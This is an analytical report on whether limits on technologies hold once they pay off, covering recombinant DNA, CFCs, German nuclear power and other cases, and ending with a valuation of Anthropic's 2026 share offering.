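Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. If they put an animal gene into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the gene as it multiplies and may produce the protein the gene codes for. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the human gut bacterium *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack warned that the altered bacteria might spread and cause disease, and the laboratory put off the experiment.

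Two years later her fellow student John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, put frog genes into bacteria. The result made both the danger and the commercial possibilities seem closer. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Unlike the balloon ban, this moratorium held up work that some researchers were ready to do.

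Hopes of profit were already high. In May 1974 the *New York Times* had described bacteria that might one day make insulin for diabetics. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter asking for the moratorium, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg worried publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Anticipated value evidently didn't prevent the moratorium, perhaps because a pause of a few months would cost investors little when any product was years away.

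In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The organizers kept the ethics of altering human genes and possible military uses off the agenda. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

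Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech two months before the guidelines appeared. In the race to copy the human insulin gene, the company used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines restricted less than DNA from human cells. A rival team from Harvard used human DNA and had to work in a high-security British military laboratory. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. Genentech announced its success on 6 September 1978, according to *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*, a history of another early biotechnology drug.

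Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records how NIH then relaxed its rules:

- In December 1978 it loosened the requirements and created a procedure for revising them, which the original guidelines had lacked.
- In January 1980 it allowed less secure laboratories for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80 percent of studies.
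- In November 1980 it lowered the requirements again.
- In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12.
- In April 1982 it relaxed the guidelines further but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The initial revision was slow. NIH director Donald Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the health secretary's office received a telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, celebrating the end of the struggle. Congress also considered restrictions, from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

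### Did the profits or the evidence weaken the DNA rules?

Johnson attributes the changes mainly to a belief that early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. By 1977 specialists in infectious disease had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. It survives poorly in the human gut, and adding a few genes would not give it the many traits a dangerous bacterium needs. NIH researchers also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus was.

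The way the limits were relaxed fits this explanation quite well. NIH's advisory committee first relaxed them for the strain with the best safety evidence, and it remained cautious about genes for toxins and drug resistance. In 1981 two scientists proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines compulsory, even though investors were by then excited about biotechnology. When Genentech first sold shares in October 1980, the price rose from $35 to as much as $88 that day, although the company had no drug on the market.

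But the people estimating the risk had a stake in the outcome. Many committee members did this kind of research or worked closely with people who did. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in NIH regulating research it paid for. Cohen campaigned against legislation while Stanford was seeking a patent on his technique. According to Yi, complaints about how regulation and patents affected scientific competition had increasingly displaced worries about safety by the late 1970s. Wright's *Molecular Politics* treats the rules in both Britain and the United States as the outcome of a struggle among companies, scientists, universities, unions and campaigners.

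Companies also wanted permission to grow altered bacteria in large amounts, which the relaxed research rules did not give them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its own limit on quantity, and in 1982 the biotechnology firm Biogen was negotiating to exceed it a hundredfold. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that in June a technician nearly ruined the plan by pouring five gallons of altered bacteria down a sink. The city's limit was still binding after the federal one had mostly gone, even though Biogen had a great deal to gain from exceeding it.

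The new evidence probably explains most of the relaxation, including which experiments NIH freed from the limits first. Expected profits and scientific rivalry more likely explain why the limits were relaxed so quickly and why the bills in Congress failed. This research has caused no known epidemic in nearly half a century, which suggests that the lower estimates of risk were right, whatever the motives of the people who made them.

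All five changes came before regulators approved the first drug made this way, human insulin, in October 1982. R was still zero for patients but already positive for biologists, who were using the technique every day and were well organized to defend it. However, the case gives little support to the timing claim, because the claim is about technologies with the same harm, and here the expected harm was falling while the expected value rose.

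Dropping the limit was also consistent with a policy of waiting to learn. The moratorium and the guidelines delayed research by perhaps two or three years, and scientists used some of that time to find out whether the danger was real. James Watson had supported the moratorium but later regretted it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes the summary he wrote with John Tooze, which describes a drama that began with calls for a worldwide moratorium and ended almost eight years later in a "worldwide boom industry". If the evidence had been alarming, that boom would have made it much harder to tighten the rules.

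### What does a failed limit leave behind?

The limits on recombinant DNA left institutions that still operate. Universities have local biosafety committees that review experiments, and NIH has guidelines it can tighten if a new danger appears. The submarine rule survived mainly as a statement of law. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships without warning.

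The failed limits on bombing test the argument, described earlier, that early bans help later lawmakers. The unadopted rules of 1923 drew on the declarations of 1899 and 1907. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s. At the start of the Second World War, several governments promised to spare civilians. In 1963 a Tokyo court used the 1923 rules to judge the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments did not agree on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

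But the diplomats of 1977 had also seen the Second World War and Vietnam, and their treaty allows attacks on military targets while protecting civilians. The Hague declarations had prohibited all bombing from the air. The 1977 rules are much closer to the position of the French lawyer Louis Renault, who argued against renewing the ban in 1907. He said that an army may destroy an arsenal but not a hospital, whether it uses a cannon or a balloon.

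Defenders of early rules can reply that the proposed ban pushed its opponents into making a concession. To avoid renewing the ban, France suggested adding the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that the rule would cover aircraft, and the conference agreed. But an attacker could claim that almost any city with troops or guns in it was defended. The promises made in 1939 no longer held by the end of 1940, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians before the war ended.

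## Have technologies been given up after they were already paying?

Governments have ended the use of technologies that millions of people relied on every day. Two of the clearest cases are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, and nuclear power in Germany. Realized value (R) was high in both cases when the limits took effect, so the timing claim predicts that restraint would be hard to adopt and would collapse quickly. Restraint was hard to adopt, but it has lasted.

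### CFCs

Researchers at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s. The chemicals were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous, which made them ideal for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, as Maxwell and Briscoe report in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

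In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs are stable enough to drift there intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but it opposed any limits before then. It later explained in a position statement that it had reasoned ozone loss would be gradual, leaving time for research. A spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. Those figures covered everything that depended on CFCs, and the country would lose much less if companies could switch to substitutes.

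Replacing CFCs in sprays was easy. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, gave them up in 1975, and other companies followed. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) records that CFC emissions from aerosols fell 41 percent before the federal ban began, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. From October 1978, manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays. CPSC, the US consumer-safety regulator, had expected the ban to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold each year. Regulators exempted uses they considered essential, including some medical inhalers.

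CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners had no cheap alternative, and efforts to restrict those uses stalled. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, and producers and users formed an alliance to oppose them. New scientific reports then lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on that research in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), but customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

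In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it or could yet prove its cause, but it frightened people far more than forecasts of gradual loss had. The next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. They agreed to halve production of the main CFCs from its 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

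In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year, and all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in the United States in 1987 used CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont thought a replacement refrigerant was at least five years away, and a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Governments nevertheless agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got later deadlines and money from a fund that rich countries paid into.

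Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont changed sides partly for profit. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and margins were thin. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. *Du Pont*, a campaign paper critical of the company, quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN's environment programme, who suggested that expired patents on CFCs were another motive. DuPont officials denied that. They also said that nobody discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but the company had worked out its commercial strategy two years earlier.

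The profits were far from certain. Electronics companies switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes too. So DuPont was acting on anticipated profits when it supported a limit on a product it was already selling. Hopes of profit had weakened the rules on deep-sea mining, but they strengthened the limit on CFCs because the profits would come from the replacement.

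Each user paid only a little more. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 percent, to the cost of the refrigerator.

The Montreal Protocol has stopped 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Factories still use some of these chemicals as raw materials, and emissions from this use could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

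### German nuclear power

In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with electricity companies to close Germany's reactors gradually. It made the agreement law in 2002, according to DW's *Germany's nuclear phaseout explained*. Most of the closures were many years away, and only two plants had shut by 2010. That year Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14, according to The Climate Bridge's *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout*. So far the case fits the timing claim well, because the government postponed the closures just as it was about to start closing profitable plants.

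Merkel, who trained as a physicist, had said in 2006 that she would always consider it absurd to shut safe nuclear plants that emit no carbon dioxide. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives, according to DW. An important state election was less than two weeks away, and the Greens went on to lead that state's government. In August a new law permanently closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine.

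Nuclear power supplied nearly a quarter of Germany's electricity before the closures, according to Enerdata's *Germany will abandon nuclear power*. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, put its share at 22 percent in 2010 and 11 percent a decade later, while the share from renewable energy grew from 17 to 45 percent. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, delayed a few months by the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They were producing about 5 percent of Germany's electricity by then, according to Zimová (2026), in *German chancellor*.

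Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €35 to €95 per resident. Most of that cost is the monetary value assigned to deaths from air pollution.

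An earlier version of the study, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) under the same title, put the cost at about $12 billion a year. It estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, or fewer than 500 a year if spread over the period since 2011. These figures are uncertain because nobody can observe what Germany would have burned with its reactors running. But Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the closures seem worthwhile only if one greatly overestimates the risk or cost of an accident.

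Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey cited by Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*. He points out that a nuclear accident is visible and frightening, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power plant. Households also had nothing to miss, since electricity from coal works just as well. The plants' owners did lose, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

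Many German politicians now regret the decision. In the 2025 election campaign, Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats promised to examine whether the newest reactors could restart, but his coalition with the Social Democrats did not take up the idea. In January 2026 Merz, by then chancellor, called the phase-out a major strategic mistake. In March European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the same of Europe's turn away from nuclear power, according to Bloomberg's *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026). Merz replied that he regretted Germany's decision but called it "irreversible", as Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports. His energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called the exit a "huge mistake" but also ruled out a return to conventional reactors, according to Defence24.

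Others think a restart is possible. The far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed one in March, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), a report by Taiwan's news agency CNA. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But the owners are already decommissioning every unit, as World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'* notes, and each year of decommissioning makes a restart more expensive. The absence of nuclear power in Germany has become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense, which helps to explain why the limit remains even though the government no longer believes in it.

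### Leaded petrol and whaling

Companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923, because lead stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. By the 1970s nearly every driver in the world used it. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust but stop working if lead coats them, so carmakers wanted unleaded fuel. Blood tests then showed that the average American's lead level had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as the amount of lead in petrol fell. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to remove about 90 percent of the remaining lead. Refiners could make good fuel in other ways at little extra cost, so only the few companies that made the additive lost much. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

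Commercial whaling is a weaker counterexample, because it had lost most of its value by the time governments stopped it. For decades the International Whaling Commission allowed catches far larger than whale populations could sustain. In 1982 its member governments voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium that began in the 1985–86 season. By then whales were scarce, few countries still had large fleets, and vegetable and mineral oils had replaced whale oil. Norway, Iceland and Japan still wanted to hunt, and all three later resumed commercial whaling.

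### Why these late limits lasted

A cheap substitute seems to have mattered most. The United States restricted CFCs in sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, because companies had other propellants. It did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators, although they threatened the same ozone. People who give up a technology lose only the difference in value between it and its best replacement. If CFCs are worth 100 to their users and the replacement is worth 95, then R is 100, but users lose only 5 by switching.

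Limits on a technology can also help create its substitute. DuPont committed more than $75 million to research on substitutes in 1988 and 1989, after the protocol had created a market for them. Falkner argues that companies' technical choices in turn determined how fast governments could tighten the treaty.

Visible harm mainly explains when governments acted. The ozone hole and Fukushima each changed policy within about two years, even though scientists were still arguing over the cause of the hole and the accident was on the other side of the world. But visible harm alone is not enough to make governments give up a technology. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, yet no government proposes to give up cars, because nothing else does the same job.

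Restraint was also easier because the losers were few, received compensation, or each lost too little to organize. DuPont was the largest producer and had the most at stake, so Olson's theory would predict a strong defence, and DuPont put one up for a decade. It stopped when it expected to gain from the limit. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would be harder, because the costs of cutting emissions fall on a few powerful industries while the benefits are spread widely.

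### The historical cases side by side

The table covers the main cases so far. "Realized value" means the value of the restricted use at the time of the limit, before subtracting the value of any substitute.

| Limit | Anticipated value | Realized value | Visible harm | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Low | Almost none | Little | Ordinary bullets | Held against people, weakened against equipment |
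| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Moderate for Britain | Some, in colonial wars | Yes | Ordinary bullets | Britain accepted it in 1907 |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Uncertain, then rising | None | No | Artillery, at short range | Lapsed in 1905 |
| Submarine attacks without warning, 1930 | High in a major war | None in peacetime | Yes | Surface warships, for some navies | Broke down in wartime |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | Falling | None | No | Missiles | Cancelled |
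| Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, 1967 and 1971 | Low | None | No | Missiles and submarines | Held so far |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Disputed | None | Noise | Subsonic jets | Cancelled |
| Supersonic flight over the US, 1973 | Low, rising by 2025 | None | Noise | Subsonic jets | President ordered repeal in 2025 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High | Some for researchers, none for patients | No | Few | Relaxed from 1978 |
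| Leaded petrol, 1970s | Low beyond existing use | High | Yes | Other refining methods | Held |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions, mid-1970s | Low | None | Radioactive gas | Ordinary drilling and digging | Ended |
| Hostile changes to the environment, 1977 | Low | Almost none | Little | Ordinary weapons | Held |
| CFCs in US sprays, 1978 | Low beyond existing use | High | Not yet | Cheap | Held |
| Mining the Moon, 1979 | Distant | None | No | Mines on Earth | Main space powers never joined |
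| Deep-sea mining, 1982 | High, then low, then high | None | No | Mines on land | Weakened in 1994, under attack since 2025 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Low | Low by then | Yes | Other oils | Mostly held |
| Clinch River reactor, 1983 | Falling | None | No | Ordinary reactors | Cancelled |
| CFCs in most uses, 1987 | Growing | High | Ozone hole | Expected within years | Held, then tightened |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Distant | None | Oil spills | Mines elsewhere | Held |
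| Super Collider, 1993 | Scientific, hard to price | None | No | Other colliders, partly | Cancelled |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | None | By analogy only | Ordinary weapons | Held |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Decades more operation | High | Fukushima | Coal, imports, renewables | Held |
| Harvard's stratospheric experiment, 2024 | Very high, but spread worldwide | None | No | Cutting emissions | Ended, while others continued |

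R was zero or close to it in 16 of the 23 rows. In five of those, the limit failed or looks likely to fail. In the other seven rows, the technology was already delivering some value, and only the limits on recombinant DNA were substantially undone. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the timing claim were true.

### What the table cannot show

The late cases are in the table because they succeeded. Historians write about the ozone treaty because it is famous, while most failed attempts to give up a profitable technology never produced a limit. Suppose campaigners try to restrain 50 technologies early and 50 late. The early attempts produce 20 limits, of which 12 last. The late attempts produce only five, and all five last. Anyone who studied only the limits would find that all of the late ones last, compared with 60 percent of the early ones. Yet 24 percent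 of the early attempts produce lasting restraint, compared with 10 percent of the late attempts.

The column for anticipated value relies on hindsight. Bombs in orbit look useless partly because nobody deployed them, and the American airliner looks like a bad investment partly because Concorde was one. The people deciding at the time saw a wide range of forecasts, and the table reduces each range to a word or two.

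The effects of low value and early timing are also hard to separate. Eleven limits held, or ended a programme, while R was close to zero. In nine of them the anticipated value was low, distant, falling or disputed, so we can't tell whether the restraint worked because it came early or because there was little to give up. The exceptions are the collider, whose value is hard to estimate, and the Harvard experiment, where only one team was stopped.

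The 23 rows also provide fewer than 23 independent tests, because the two bans of 1899 came from the same conference and CFCs appear twice. Cancelling a programme is also different from keeping a treaty, since one refusal to renew a budget can end a programme, while a treaty needs many governments to keep obeying it.

### What AI Impacts learned from its cases

The three cases AI Impacts investigated have the same selection problem, but the estimated losses are large. AI Impacts estimates that countries that restricted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It estimates a loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion from forgoing COVID-19 vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

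Korzekwa thinks the three cases show that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulations back them up. A company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics, he suggests, might not have survived. He also thinks scientists have unusual influence early on. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a 2006 paper on cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Korzekwa adds that regulators have a reason to be cautious, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

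Korzekwa's most useful lesson for the timing claim is that limiting the use of a technology also slows its development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Public opposition and new regulations then reduced construction, which gave companies fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. Poor project management probably also contributed. If he is right, an early limit can last because it keeps the technology from becoming valuable enough to fight over. The supersonic flight ban may have worked this way for 50 years. An early limit can't work this way if development continues elsewhere, as it did with airships after 1899.

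Korzekwa warns that his summary sounds more confident than he is. He is also unsure how far the lessons apply to AI, whose value he expects companies to capture more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

### Does realized value or confident expectation predict failure better?

Six limits in the table failed or have come under serious attack: those on balloons, submarines, recombinant DNA, the Moon, the deep seabed and supersonic flight over land. Of the six, only recombinant DNA was already delivering value when its limit began. So R is a poor predictor of failure in this sample.

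Confident expectation explains the cases better, but only if it can be measured without knowing the outcome. One rough test is whether companies or armed forces were committing money or making detailed plans for the restricted use before the limit gave way. They were in five of the six cases, the exception being the Moon. France and Germany were building airships, American naval planners were preparing for submarine warfare, and investors were funding Genentech, The Metals Company and Boom Supersonic. By contrast, when Congress stopped paying for the American airliner, no private investor took over.

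The test also gives false alarms. The US army had signed a contract for laser weapons weeks before the Pentagon cancelled them, and Germany's electricity companies had been planning for at least another decade of nuclear power. In both cases, those with a stake in the technology lost to people who could see, or vividly imagine, the harm.

These failures show that anticipated value can be enough to defeat a limit. They don't show that anticipated value creates as much resistance as equal realized value, because the sample leaves out technologies like the car that became too useful for anyone to restrain. Confident expectation probably better predicts whether an existing limit will fail, while realized value, especially where no substitute exists, may better predict whether governments will adopt a limit at all.

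## How much of an AI company's price rests on future earnings?

In most historical cases, anticipated value can at best be described with a word such as "low" or "distant". Share prices give a rough figure for AI, because investors pay today for profits that AI companies have not yet made.

### Splitting a price in two

Suppose a company earns E a year and investors discount future money at a rate r. If earnings never grow, their present value is

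E/(1 + r) + E/(1 + r)² + E/(1 + r)³ + … = E/r.

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a company that earns $10 a share every year is worth $100 a share. If the shares cost $150, buyers must expect earnings to grow, and they are paying $50 for that growth. In general,

price = E/r + growth value.

*Growth value* is the part of the price above E/r, the value of current earnings if they continued forever without growth. For the company's owners, growth value corresponds roughly to anticipated value (A), and E/r to realized value (R). The match is only rough because E/r is also a forecast, which counts future profits that even an existing business has not yet earned.

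Choosing r takes judgement. The US government was paying 5.02 percent a year to borrow for ten years on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Setting r at 10 percent adds about five percentage points to that for risk, which is not much for a young company in a new industry.

### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Its run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, was therefore $68 billion.

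The calculation also needs a profit margin, and Anthropic doesn't have a stable one yet. Suppose a third of its revenue became profit after tax. Brightman (2026), in *Moat or Mirage?*, an analysis for the investment firm Research Affiliates, uses the same margin for AI companies and calls it "extremely generous". Anthropic would then earn about $22.7 billion a year, and at 10 percent the current business would be worth

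$22.7 billion ÷ 0.10 = $227 billion.

That is 15 percent of the price. The other 85 percent, about $1.27 trillion, is growth value. Other margins and discount rates give the following shares of the price for the current business:

| Net margin | 8% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| One-third | 19% | 15% | 13% |
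| 50% | 28% | 23% | 19% |

The bottom row is out of reach for now. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing power in the latest quarter covered by *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, finance professor Aswath Damodaran's review of the company's accounts (Damodaran, 2026). The remaining 52 percent has to cover staff, sales and taxes before any of it is profit.

No profit margin could make Anthropic's current business worth $1.5 trillion. If the company had no costs, its revenue would be worth $680 billion when discounted at 10 percent, or 45 percent of the price. Even if investors also considered this revenue as safe as a US government bond and discounted it at 5.02 percent, it would be worth about $1.35 trillion.

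Anthropic's current earnings support none of its price. Its securities filing of 2 November showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. The company had projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Even if that quarterly profit had continued forever, it would have been worth only about $22 billion before tax, or 1.5 percent of the price.

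The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this is a poor guide to the business. Most of the loss came from accounting for notes that lenders could exchange for shares. That right costs a company more as its shares become more valuable, so rising expectations probably caused much of the loss.

Zero may be too low an estimate of current earnings, because a growing company spends money now on products it will sell later. If Anthropic stopped training new models, its costs would fall immediately. But Brightman counts developing the next model as a running cost, not an investment, because he finds that leading models routinely become obsolete within 12 months. If Anthropic stopped training, earned $22.7 billion a year for three years, and then lost its customers to better models, those profits would be worth about $56 billion, or less than 4 percent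 of the price. If Brightman is right, 15 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate.

The formula also leaves out cash. Damodaran puts Anthropic's cash at $114 billion before the offering, and EconoTimes reports that the company's share sales in November raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. If the $1.5 trillion includes the proceeds, the two sums together make up about 16 percent of the price, and growth value falls to roughly 70 percent. But Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so its shareholders may never receive the cash.

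### How much growth are buyers paying for?

Brightman calculates that in late May 2026 investors valued the leading AI companies at roughly 20 to 35 times their annual sales, with Anthropic near the bottom of the range and OpenAI near the top. If a third of sales were profit, those prices would be about 61 to 106 times earnings. At a 10 percent discount rate, a business that never grows is worth ten times its earnings, so current profits at that margin would have justified about 16 percent of the lower price and 9 percent of the higher one. Anthropic's offering price was 22 times its run-rate revenue, so the multiple had hardly changed since May.

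Bankers and investors made this look less extreme by using a later year's revenue. They valued Anthropic on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Outlook Business's summary of the Reuters report. The offering price was less than eight times that forecast.

Suppose Anthropic earns the forecast $65 billion in 2028. If earnings then stayed flat, the business would be worth $650 billion in 2028, or about $540 billion discounted to 2026. That is 36 percent of the offering price. Profits made in the meantime would raise the share slightly, but well over half the price would still depend on growth after 2028.

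PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, estimated that to justify an earlier price of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. PitchBook estimated that it was about 44 percent in the second quarter, but no one can verify revenue four years ahead from the accounts. If the gross margin fell below 35 percent, PitchBook thinks a fair value would be 70 to 81 percent lower. The offering price in November was 55 percent higher than the price PitchBook examined.

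Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in October, almost exactly the valuation at which it sold shares three weeks later. He assumed its revenue would reach nearly $1 trillion in 2036, which would require growth of about 31 percent a year for ten years from the third-quarter rate. A rough check gives a similar answer. With a one-third margin, revenue of $1 trillion would produce $333 billion in profit. At ten times earnings, the company would be worth $3.3 trillion in 2036, or about $1.3 trillion in present value.

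The result depends heavily on that revenue forecast. Damodaran considered revenues from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. In the rough check, Anthropic is worth about $260 billion today at the lower figure and about $1.9 trillion at the higher one. In the low case, buyers at $83 a share lose more than four-fifths of their money even though revenue nearly triples in ten years.

Anthropic has also described its potential market as $30 trillion a year, which Fortune (2026) notes is roughly the output of the whole US economy. This figure is the most a company could theoretically earn if it captured every possible sale, so it provides almost no evidence about what Anthropic will earn.

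The split also shows how different limits would affect shareholders. If a government let Anthropic keep selling its existing services but permanently stopped it from developing anything better, shareholders would lose most of the $1.27 trillion in growth value, even if every current customer stayed. If the same rule applied to every company for only one year, and growth then resumed as before, the growth value would arrive a year later. Discounted at 10 percent, it would be worth about $1.16 trillion, a loss of $116 billion. That is about 8 percent of the offering price but 1.7 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue.

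Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than most to accept such a loss. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. Whether directors would use this freedom against investors' wishes is untested, at least since the company went public.

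### How reliable is the price?

Damodaran expected investors to price Anthropic, by applying a multiple to a figure such as run-rate revenue, rather than value it by estimating its future cash flows. If he was right, growth value partly measures what buyers think other buyers will pay.

Anthropic's share price has moved much faster than anything in its accounts. The shares reached $115.10 on their first day of trading, 19 November, and fell to $73.85 on 25 November during a wider sell-off in AI shares. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. That is a rise of 64 percent in six trading days.

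Part of the explanation is that few of the shares trade. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, about 6 percent of the total, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price of the whole company.

Reports of the company's total value also differ, apparently because they count the shares differently. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion at about $119 a share, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion at about $122. The second figure is the better one to compare with the offering valuation of $1.5 trillion, because both imply 18 billion shares.

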